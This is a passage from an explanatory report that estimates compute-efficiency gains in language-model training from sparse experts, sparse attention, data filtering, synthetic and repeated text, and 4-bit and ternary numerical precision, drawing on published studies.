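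Loss may also overstate the gain on some tasks. In Abnar and colleagues' tests, models with the same loss did about equally well on language understanding and general knowledge whatever their sparsity, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, against 48.0 for the dense model. Abnar and colleagues suspect that sparse models do too little computation per token for such tasks, and suggest that longer written reasoning could make up for it. In a test on school mathematics problems, one sparse model gained more from each extra word of reasoning than would be expected of dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

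### Expert counts in open models

Developers have continued to make their models sparser, according to their descriptions of models that anyone can download. The last column applies the fitted formula above at 10^22 FLOP. It assumes the best expert size for every model, which isolates the effect of using a smaller share of the experts.

| Model | Released | Experts used per layer | Total and active parameters | Gain implied by the formula |
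|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 2 of 8 | 47 billion, 13 billion | 2.4x |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9 of 257 | 671 billion, 37 billion | 6.9x |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 9 of 385 | 1,000 billion, 32 billion | 8.1x |
| Qwen3-Next | September 2025 | 11 of 513 | 80 billion, 3 billion | 8.4x |

(The counts include one shared expert in each of the last three models.)

By this formula, the change from Mixtral to DeepSeek-V3 gave a 2.9x gain, but the change from DeepSeek-V3 to Qwen3-Next gave only about 1.2x. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, kept the same number of experts in Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Going from one active expert in 50 to one in 256 would give another 1.5x at most. If the gains followed a power law, the same step would give 2.3x.

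Developers consider more than training compute when choosing how sparse to make a model, so the slower increase in sparsity could reflect memory requirements as much as shrinking gains. Either way, most of the available gain from sparsity probably came in a single year. Adding more experts will probably bring smaller gains unless training runs keep growing, since a sparse model's advantage over a dense one increases with compute even if its design stays the same.

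### Sparse attention

A mixture of experts leaves attention untouched, and doubling the length of an input roughly quadruples the work that attention takes. Abnar and colleagues give a formula for the compute per token that shows when this matters. For one layer with a single active expert of standard size, it is proportional to

4 + 12 + 2n/d

where n is the input length in tokens and d is the model's width. The 4 stands for the matrices that prepare and combine the vectors in attention, the 12 for the expert, and 2n/d for comparing tokens and collecting information from them.

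Sparse attention computes attention from each token to only k of the earlier tokens, which replaces n with k in the last term. For example, the width could be 4,096 and k could be 2,048.

| Input length | Ordinary attention | Sparse attention | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 18 | 17 | 1.06x |
| 32,768 tokens | 32 | 17 | 1.9x |
| 128,000 tokens | 78.5 | 17 | 4.6x |

The saving is negligible for short inputs and grows with length. At any given length it is limited, because the other 16 units of work remain. At 128,000 tokens, even eliminating all the work of attention would reduce the total work by only a factor of 4.9.

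The model also needs a way to select which tokens to attend to. Some designs use a fixed rule, such as selecting the most recent few thousand tokens, which takes almost no computation but may miss something important further back. Others score all the earlier tokens with a simple calculation and keep those with the highest scores. If scoring takes a tenth as much work as ordinary attention, the total at 128,000 tokens rises from 17 to about 23 and the saving falls from 4.6x to 3.4x.

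Sanderson and colleagues found that sparse attention made their small models learn less efficiently, but those models did not process very long inputs. Results at larger scales are more encouraging. In February 2025, DeepSeek reported that a 27-billion-parameter model trained with sparse attention from the start matched one with ordinary attention on average across its benchmarks. When the model generated text with 64,000 tokens of context, the attention step ran up to 11.6 times faster. Reading stored information about earlier tokens takes much of the time in that step. The speedup applies only to attention, so it does not contradict the smaller savings in the table.

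In September 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which ranks earlier tokens and attends only to the top 2,048. The company reported scores close to those of its predecessor, which used ordinary attention, and cut its prices by more than half. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, adopted the method in its GLM-5 model in February 2026. These results come from the developers themselves, and a model can score well on average but still fail at tasks that require many scattered details at once.

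For inputs of a fixed length, sparse attention is close to a one-time gain. Developers can reduce k further, but attention soon accounts for so little of the total compute that further reductions hardly help. The gain can keep growing if people give models longer and longer inputs, much as the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with training compute.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3 shows how much training compute several efficiency improvements can save together, and how hard it is to tell how much each one contributed. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-V3's final training run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model released five months earlier. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, and Meta used 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. The table also gives the parameter and token counts that the two companies published.

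| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute, by the 6ND rule | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $5.6 million | $62 million | 11.1 |

Epoch AI credits DeepSeek's result to the mixture of experts, to a more compact form of attention memory, and to training partly in lower precision. The table suggests that having fewer active parameters accounts for nearly all of the difference in chip-hours. Each chip did about as much useful arithmetic per hour in both runs, even though DeepSeek did much of its work in 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process up to twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The H800's connections to other chips are slower than the H100's, and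 sparse models depend heavily on those connections. Lower precision may therefore have made up for time lost to communication. If so, it was essential to the low cost, even though its effect doesn't show up in the ratios.

The 11x does not measure the gain from sparsity, because DeepSeek also had different training data and its model does better than Llama on many tests. Extending Tian and colleagues' formula to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP gives a gain of about 12x for a model as sparse as DeepSeek-V3. That would explain the whole difference without any contribution from data or other improvements, which seems unlikely. The estimate also extrapolates four orders of magnitude beyond the training runs used to fit the formula.

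The $5.6 million also covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the experiments that led to the design, so developing the model cost DeepSeek more than that. A competitor who copied the published design could avoid some of those costs, but could switch from dense to sparse only once.

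## Data quality: experiments that vary data and model separately

To separate the effect of a better design from that of better training text, researchers have to train the same model on different texts, and different models on the same text. Comparisons between finished models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, can't separate the two.

### From web pages to training text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and developers process it in several steps. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured what many of these steps contribute. It fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and changed only the data. Its main score averages 22 tests and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

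The first step is extraction, which separates the readable text of a page from its code. Models trained on text from two extraction programs scored 24.1 and 24.5, compared with 20.7 for the text that Common Crawl supplies. Simple rules then remove spam, pages in the wrong language and repetitive pages. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. Li and colleagues tried two deduplication methods and found almost no difference in the results.

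Classifier filtering is more selective. The developer trains a small program to distinguish examples of good text from random web pages, then keeps only the documents with the highest scores. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text scored 35.7 when the good examples were Wikipedia articles, and 41.0 when they were answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Keeping the top 10% of documents worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

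Developers may also mix in other sources. Adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers raised the score of C4, an older web collection, by 2.2 points but lowered the score of the best filtered collection by 1.2 points. In synthetic rewriting, a language model turns web pages into clearer prose or into questions and answers.

Loss on a fixed text is a poor way to compare these steps because it depends on how closely the training text resembles the test text. A model trained on encyclopedia articles will predict other encyclopedia articles well, even if it is worse at everything else. Testing each model on text from its own collection doesn't solve the problem, since a collection full of repetitive spam would give a very low loss. Gundlach and colleagues mention this difficulty when explaining why they ran no experiments on datasets.

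Benchmarks avoid this problem but have a similar one. A filter that favours text in question-and-answer form may help most on tests made of questions. Li and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with two of their tests and found that the scores did not fall, so copied test questions probably do not explain their results, though a similarity in style between the filtered text and the tests still might.

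### How much the collections differ

Li and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 140 billion tokens from each of several public collections. The models trained on four older collections scored between 34.2 and 36.9. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline, which the team built from the steps that worked best, scored 44.1. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a rival collection filtered for educational value, scored 38.7. Doubling the FineWeb-Edu tokens, which doubles the training compute, raised the score only to 41.9, so DCLM-Baseline's advantage over FineWeb-Edu is more than 2x in compute.

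Based on this study, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from DCLM-Baseline at about 10x. They note that most older web collections are within 3x of one another. By this account, developers gained little from each new collection for years before DCLM-Baseline brought a large gain in one step.

The comparisons with commercial models are less reliable. A model trained on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline roughly matched Meta's Llama 2 7B on the main score (48.9 against 49.2) with a seventh of the training compute. But Meta wanted a small model that takes little compute to run, so it trained Llama 2 7B on nearly 290 tokens per parameter, far more than the roughly 20 that make the best use of training compute. Some of the sevenfold saving therefore comes from stopping training earlier, when each extra token still helps more.

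### Crossing seven recipes with seven collections

Patel and Han varied data and models together, choosing one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and include changes to the optimiser, positional encoding, normalisation and activation function. The collections run from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. UltraFineWeb draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier that predicts which documents will improve a model.

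Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length. They scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They then calculated the compute-equivalent gain of each newer recipe and collection.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range (one standard deviation) |
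|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0x | 1.51x | 1.45–1.57x |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7x | 1.24x | 1.19–1.29x |
| Both | about 15x | 1.57x | 1.49–1.65x |

The 15x is the joint yearly rate compounded over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44x, three times as much. Random error probably doesn't explain the difference, because even the low ends of the two separate ranges compound to a product of 26x, which is more than the 20x from the high end of the joint range.

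This is surprising because Patel and Han also found that the two kinds of improvement hardly depend on each other. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and collection at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. A formula that adds a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

However, when the effects of better data and a better model add up in points, their compute savings do not necessarily multiply. They do multiply if every combination of data and model gains the same number of points from each tenfold increase in compute, because the curves are then parallel. Suppose instead that all combinations score at chance at 10^17 FLOP and improve at different rates from there. The target is the score that the old model reaches at 10^19 FLOP when trained on the old data, which is 10 points above chance.

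| Combination | Points per tenfold increase in compute | Compute needed for the target | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old data | 5 | 10^19 | 1x |
| New model, old data | 7 | 2.7 × 10^18 | 3.7x |
| Old model, new data | 10 | 10^18 | 10x |
| New model, new data | 12 | 6.8 × 10^17 | 14.7x |

In this invented example, the point gains from the new model and the new data add up at every budget. At 10^19 FLOP, the new model adds 4 points, the new data adds 10, and together they add 14. Yet the joint efficiency gain is 14.7x, while the product of the separate gains is 37x. The joint gain is smaller because the new data lets the old model reach the target at 10^18 FLOP, and at that budget the new model adds only 2 points.

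Part of the shortfall may also come from real overlap between the improvements. The additive formula leaves 12% of the variation unexplained, and Patel and Han trained only one model for each of the 49 combinations. A formula that fits the whole grid well can also be wrong about the combination of the newest recipe and the newest data. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the model alone.

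The gains don't multiply, so the gain credited to data depends on which change comes first. Adding the new data first gives 12x, and the new recipe then adds 1.25x, while adding the recipe first gives 3.7x, and the data then adds about 4x. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley method does, attributes 7x to data and 2.1x to the recipe, which makes data about 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

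#### What might change at larger scales

The largest of these training runs used 10^19 FLOP, millions of times less than a leading company's runs. Patel and Han argue that model research mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, a benefit that hardly shows up in such small runs. They give this as one reason their joint rate of 1.57x a year is well below the 3x that Ho and colleagues estimated.

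The measured gain from data could grow or shrink with more compute. Under the corrected balance of data and parameters, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 7 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10^21 FLOP needs about 91 billion, or ten passes through OpenWebText, so larger collections would gain an advantage from size alone. But bad text may harm larger models less because they have more capacity to spare, which would reduce the benefit of filtering.

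The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. The Pile, a collection from 2020 that includes code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and the Pile might well do better than OpenWebText on a programming test. The scores are noisy too. One newer recipe, NeoX, did worse than GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOP even though it had a lower loss on the same text.

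### The case that algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

One AI researcher argued in 2025 that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because forecasters use it for all progress not explained by growth in compute, much of which may come from better data. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger dataset that is much closer to the tasks used to evaluate models, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

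The comparison supports a large role for data, but it does not give a multiplier for quality. Part of Qwen3's advantage comes from training on more text, which takes more compute. The researcher also concedes that Llama 2 might do better at things nobody tests, such as recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. He argues from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes that developers test the claim by training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han later ran a similar test at a small scale, and their results broadly support his argument.

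If he is right, sustaining past rates of progress depends heavily on whether developers can keep improving their data. Once a developer has extracted the text properly and removed the duplicates, there is little more to gain from either step.

### Filtering a finite stock

Filters were still improving in 2026. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a filter that significantly improved the scores of Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens, compared with random selection from the same web collections. The filter also did better than FineWeb-Edu's method, but that comparison is inconclusive because the two methods scored text with different language models.

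But a stricter filter leaves less text. Li and colleagues filtered 240 trillion tokens down to 3.8 trillion. If a better classifier kept only the best tenth of those, 380 billion tokens would remain. A developer who wanted to train on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3 8B, would have to go through them about 40 times.

#### What repeated text is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of doing this. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes, or epochs, over the same text. Then they worked out how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss in a single pass. The average value of a repeated token is

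value = (F − U) / (D − U)

where U is the number of unique tokens, D is the number of training tokens including repeats, and F is the equivalent number of fresh tokens. A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as new text.

Tokens in the second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. The average value of repeats then fell, and reached one half after roughly

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs

where N is the number of parameters. This gives about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. In the first case, a trillion unique tokens would do the work of about 3.25 trillion fresh ones, at the computing cost of 5.5 trillion.

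Further repetition can increase the loss. About a quarter of the repeated runs with a suitable comparison ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. In Chai and Xiong's fitted curves for 500 million unique tokens, a 164-million-parameter model trained for 5.3 epochs has the lowest loss. Within the range they tested, using more compute for a larger model or more epochs would raise the loss. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

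The limit depends partly on the training method. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, and they cite work in which other methods, such as averaging several models, got more out of the same text. But these results make it unlikely that ever stricter filtering could support ever larger training runs.

#### When no filter is best

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this trade-off in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. The loosest filter kept about half the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often for many epochs.

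The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never reached as low a loss on unfiltered text as on most of the filtered versions. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can handle bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with the rest. Random strings of letters did little harm to their larger models. Adding web pages with their words shuffled even helped, probably because related words still appeared together.

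Much of this result comes from the scarcity of filtered text. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so a run of 11 billion tokens repeated them almost 800 times. Mohri and colleagues were therefore comparing plenty of poor text with a tiny amount of good text. A developer with the whole web faces the same choice only when the training run is large enough to use up the filtered text.

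For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb's fairly loose filter after one epoch on the 670-million-token sample, three epochs on a sample of 2 billion and ten on a sample of 10 billion. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake filtered text at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training run so far. The projection is very uncertain because 10^30 FLOP is more than a billion times the compute at which the 1-billion-parameter model reached the crossover on the largest sample.

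Li and colleagues found that the ranking of datasets hardly changed with scale, which seems to contradict this. At their smallest scale, the results for ten ways of preparing data had a correlation of 0.84 with those at 6.9 billion parameters, and at the next two scales the correlation was above 0.95. But they gave larger models more raw text to filter, so good text did not become scarcer as the models grew. Their rankings apply when a developer has enough filtered text, while Mohri and colleagues' results apply when the developer runs out of it.

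The two groups also used different measures. Mohri and colleagues mainly compared loss, averaged over three collections of text. They cite a 2025 study by Thiziri Nait Saada and colleagues, which found that a quality filter could improve benchmark scores without lowering loss on high-quality text. Filtering might therefore stay useful for some tasks after it stops lowering loss.

Filtering can probably bring repeated gains, but only up to a limit. Its multiplier may also shrink as training runs grow, a possibility Forethought raises in its discussion of scale-dependent algorithms. A method that gives a 3x gain in a small experiment could then give a much smaller one in a leading company's largest model.

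### Synthetic text

Developers with a fixed stock of text can generate more. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. A language model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by either rephrasing web pages or writing new textbook chapters from keywords.

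Mixtures gave the best results. Models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, given a large enough data budget. Rephrased text alone gave no significant advantage, and textbook chapters alone did notably worse than web text. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%.

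The web text in this experiment was unfiltered, so the gain over a well-filtered collection might be much smaller. The 5–10x figure also excludes the compute used to generate the synthetic text. Generating a token with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 billion operations, and training a 1-billion-parameter model on a token takes 6 billion. If a third of the training tokens are synthetic and the developer uses them in only one run, generating them increases total compute by almost 80%, not counting the compute needed to process the original pages. If the model being trained had 100 billion parameters, the increase would be less than 1%.

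Gains from better data would repeat almost automatically if each new generation of models wrote better training text for the next. Kang and colleagues found only limited support for this. Text from a generator with 8 billion parameters was better than text from one with 3 billion, but a generator with 70 billion gave no further improvement, and its rephrased prose was consistently worse for training. They tested this on only one small model, trained on 5 billion tokens. Larger models might still benefit from better generators, although synthetic text seemed less useful for larger models in their other experiments.

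But researchers have improved the methods for writing synthetic text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that models trained on its data scored higher on average than models trained on Nemotron-Synth, an earlier synthetic collection, by 3.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 2.0 at 3 billion and 2.6 at 8 billion. They scored higher on at least 12 of 14 tests at every size. This result is consistent with repeated gains, but it is only one improvement over one earlier collection.

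Some theoretical work predicts that training on synthetic text will damage models, an effect called model collapse. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rephrased text, but their results with textbook chapters fit the prediction. They tested only one round of training on text from an existing model, so their results can't show what happens when this is repeated over many generations.

### Expert work and the limit of human quality

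Developers also pay people for new data. Experts write out solutions step by step or record how they do a task. In a reinforcement-learning environment, a model attempts a task many times and an automatic check rewards the successful attempts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites OpenAI, which has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and the start-up Mechanize, which turns real software into difficult programming tasks.

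This work can supply knowledge that no filter could find on the web, but it costs money every year. By one 2025 estimate, the labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it from AI developers. A count of training compute leaves this spending out, so the improvements it pays for look like gains in efficiency. If developers have to spend more each year to keep up the pace, these gains are more like those from buying more chips than those from a discovery like the Transformer.

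Forethought distinguishes between the quantity of data, its quality and its coverage of different skills. It argues that quality will become harder to improve once training data matches the work of the best human experts, because developers can then no longer rely on existing human knowledge. AI systems will have to produce demonstrations better than any they have seen, for example by thinking for a long time about each one. Coverage becomes a problem when AI systems invent new techniques. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of human-written explanations and programs, but no such material would exist for a new technique.

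Forethought still expects these problems to slow progress without stopping it. Setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so reinforcement learning can already produce work beyond the human level in some areas. Forethought would be surprised if data bottlenecks more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software with little growth in compute. No experiment supports this judgement. Training data in many areas has been approaching the level of human experts for some time, which may already provide some evidence on the quality limit. If progress in those areas has not slowed, as Forethought thinks plausible, the limit probably matters less than the argument for it suggests.

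## Numerical precision and hardware utilisation

Numerical precision and hardware utilisation have fixed limits, and gains from improving either one run out well before reaching them. Nobody knows how much a model can improve with better data.

### How chips store numbers

Chips store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation in base two. The number 6, for example, is +1.5 × 2². One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits hold the power of two, and the mantissa bits hold the fraction after the leading 1 (here 0.5). More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits give finer steps within it. A 4-bit number with two exponent bits and one mantissa bit can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these.

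Shorter numbers save time because the circuit that multiplies two mantissas grows roughly with the square of their length, so a chip can fit more multipliers when the mantissas are short. The chip also has less data to fetch from memory. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

| Bits | Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | NVIDIA chip that made it fast | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) |
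|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | FP32 | 8 and 23 | Standard before 2017 | 16 (on the V100) |
| 16 | FP16 | 5 and 10 | V100, 2017 | 125 |
| 16 | BF16 | 8 and 7 | A100, 2020 | 312 |
| 8 | FP8 | 4 and 3, or 5 and 2 | H100, 2022 | 1,979 |
| 4 | FP4 | 2 and 1 | GB200, 2024 | 10,000 |

Part of the increase in the last column comes from faster chips, so isolating the effect of precision requires comparing formats on the same chip. On the V100, 16-bit arithmetic was eight times as fast as 32-bit, because NVIDIA had added circuits for multiplying 16-bit matrices. On the H100, 8-bit arithmetic was twice as fast as 16-bit. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) puts 4-bit arithmetic at four times the 16-bit speed on the GB200 and six times on the newer GB300.

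The 16x limit on the speedup from going from 16 bits to 1 assumes that each of the four halvings doubles the speed. That is only a rule of thumb, as the GB300 shows, because designers can devote more of a chip to one format. But a developer who already trains in 4 bits can halve the number of bits only twice more.

### Block scaling

The numbers in a model vary far more than the 4-bit range of 0.5 to 6 allows. Developers therefore group them into small blocks and store one scale factor per block. The chip divides each number by its block's scale factor, rounds the result to the nearest 4-bit value, and multiplies by the scale factor when it uses the number.

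In a block containing 0.9, −0.3, 0.05 and 0.03, a scale of 0.15 turns the largest number into 6, the top of the 4-bit range. The chip stores 6, −2, 0.5 and 0, which it later reads as 0.9, −0.3, 0.075 and 0. If the first number were 9 instead of 0.9, the scale would have to be 1.5, and the other three would round to zero. A single outlier can therefore erase the other values in its block, and smaller blocks reduce the number of values affected.

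The two main 4-bit formats differ in block size and in the scales they allow. MXFP4 gives each block of 32 numbers an 8-bit scale, for a total of 4.25 bits per number. The scale must be a power of two, so it can be almost twice as large as necessary, and the values 4 and 6 then go unused. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a scale that can take values between the powers of two. It needs 4.5 bits per number, plus one 32-bit scale for the whole matrix.

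### An early estimate of the useful floor

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at 3 to 16 bits. They found that lower precision has much the same effect on loss as removing parameters. If a model with N parameters uses P bits throughout, its effective number of parameters is roughly

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube appears because the parameters, the values passed between layers and the stored attention data each lose precision. The loss then follows the usual scaling curve, with N_eff in place of N.

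Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of training is proportional to N × D × P, where D is the number of tokens. The best precision came out at 7 to 8 bits for every compute budget, and going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large. Setting γ to 4 roughly reproduces both results and gives this trade-off:

| Bits | Arithmetic speed | Parameters needed to match 16 bits | Net gain |
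|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| 8 | 2x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| 4 | 4x | 3.7x | 1.1x |
| 2 | 8x | 16x | 0.5x |
| 1 | 16x | 87x | 0.2x |

On this estimate, the theoretical 16x shrinks to a useful gain of about 1.4x.

Later work found that the lowest useful precision depends on the training method and can be lower than Kumar and colleagues estimated. They fitted their formula to whole-number formats and tested it on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the formula fits floating-point training poorly at low precision. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method, which kept training stable even with 1-bit parameters and activations (the values passed between layers), and found the best trade-off at around 4 bits.

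### Training in 4 bits

Developers who train in 4 bits use 4-bit precision for only part of the work. They keep a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits, because most adjustments are much smaller than the gap between neighbouring 4-bit values. The chip rounds the inputs of the large matrix multiplications to 4 bits and adds up the results at higher precision. NVIDIA's recipe keeps attention and about 15% of the other large multiplications in 16 bits.

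The recipe also rounds gradients partly at random. The optimiser uses these values to adjust each parameter. The chip rounds a value of 2.25, for example, up to 3 a quarter of the time and down to 2 otherwise. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and such errors would add up over hundreds of thousands of steps. The recipe also uses the Hadamard transform, which spreads each outlier over its neighbours before rounding and cancels out in the multiplication.

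Much of the published evidence comes from companies that sell the chips. After NVIDIA's first report, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several recipes and combined the best parts. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a mixture-of-experts model at AMD. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports the largest run.

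| Study | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | About 1.5% (against 8 bits) |
| The same | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | About 1.5% |
| The same | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | About 2.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 1.2% |
| The same | 30 billion, 3 billion active | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 0.81% |
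| Wang and colleagues | 20 billion (total) | 2 billion | MXFP4 | 0.2% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion, 55 billion active | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | Under 0.4% |

The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is less direct than the others because NVIDIA did not train a 16-bit version from scratch. Instead, it switched copies of the model to 16 bits after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. The initial gap was between 0.25% and 0.28% each time, so the penalty did not seem to grow as training went on.

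Training in 4 bits worsened test scores less than it worsened the loss. NVIDIA's 4-bit model with 12 billion parameters scored 62.58 on a difficult knowledge test, against 62.62 for the 8-bit version, though it averaged about three points lower on coding. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes another model, for which NVIDIA tried switching to 8 bits near the end of training. The switch lowered the loss but did not improve the test scores, so NVIDIA stayed with 4 bits.

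Researchers are still reducing the penalty. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports cutting it from 0.94% to 0.59% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model by handling outliers better. But such improvements can at most eliminate the penalty, and confirming them requires long training runs. In Agrusa and colleagues' tests, the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model with every eligible layer in 4 bits trained normally for 300 billion tokens before its loss rose sharply.

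### From peak speed to net gain

Actual runs speed up much less than the chip's rated 4x. If the multiplications that switch to 4 bits take up 60% of the time, making them four times faster speeds up the whole run by only 1.8x. Calculating scales and packing the numbers into blocks also adds time. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which describes a model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, reports a speedup of only about 20% over 16 bits.

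In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) measured both speed and loss for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on up to 160 billion tokens. Comparing the two requires converting the loss penalty into extra compute. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, making up a 1% penalty takes about 1.2 times as much compute. NVIDIA's results suggest a larger increase, since MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to make up a difference of about one percentage point.

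| Recipe | Tokens per second per chip | Speedup | Loss penalty | Net gain at 1.2x per point | Net gain at 1.36x per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 18,800 | 1x | – | 1x | 1x |
| NVFP4 with NVIDIA's software | 27,600 | 1.47x | 1.34% | 1.12x | 0.97x |
| The same, with the last four blocks of layers at 16 bits | 27,100 | 1.44x | 0.87% | 1.21x | 1.10x |
| MXFP4 with Hu's software | 37,200 | 1.98x | 2.11% | 1.30x | 1.03x |

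By this calculation, a chip with four times the peak speed gives a net gain of at most 1.3x, and possibly none. This estimate is probably too low for large models. If the penalty were 0.4%, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, the 1.98x speedup would leave a net gain of about 1.8x. The calculation also assumes that a higher loss makes a model less useful, which NVIDIA's test scores only partly support.

### One- and two-bit models

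Below 4 bits, most work concerns ternary models, whose parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1 and so take log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits each. In 2025 Microsoft released a ternary model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, and reported scores comparable to those of ordinary models of similar size. Those models had different training data, so the comparison does not measure how much ternary parameters increase loss. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites a larger ternary model, DeepGrove's Maple, with 20 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active.

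*TernaryLM* (2026) compares a ternary model with a 32-bit counterpart trained on the same data. The reported scores correspond to a loss of 4.07 for the ternary model, 22% higher than the 32-bit model's 3.34. The training text was so limited that the 32-bit model badly overfitted it, so this gap is weak evidence about large models.

Even a ternary model with no loss penalty would not cut training compute by a factor of 8 or 16. Developers of such models usually round only the parameters to ternary values and keep the activations at higher precision. Kumar and colleagues explain that rounding the parameters alone saves no training compute, because current chips need both inputs of a multiplication in the same precision. The saving comes when people use the model. According to *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), if memory is the constraint, it is best to choose the lowest precision that trains stably and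 use the freed memory for more parameters.

### Compressing a finished model

A developer can also train a model at 16 bits and round its parameters afterwards, which is called post-training quantisation. This doesn't change the compute needed for training, but it reduces the memory needed to run the model. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on one 80-gigabyte chip instead of two. When a chip generates text for a single user, it spends most of its time reading parameters from memory, so reading a quarter as many bytes can also make generation up to four times faster.

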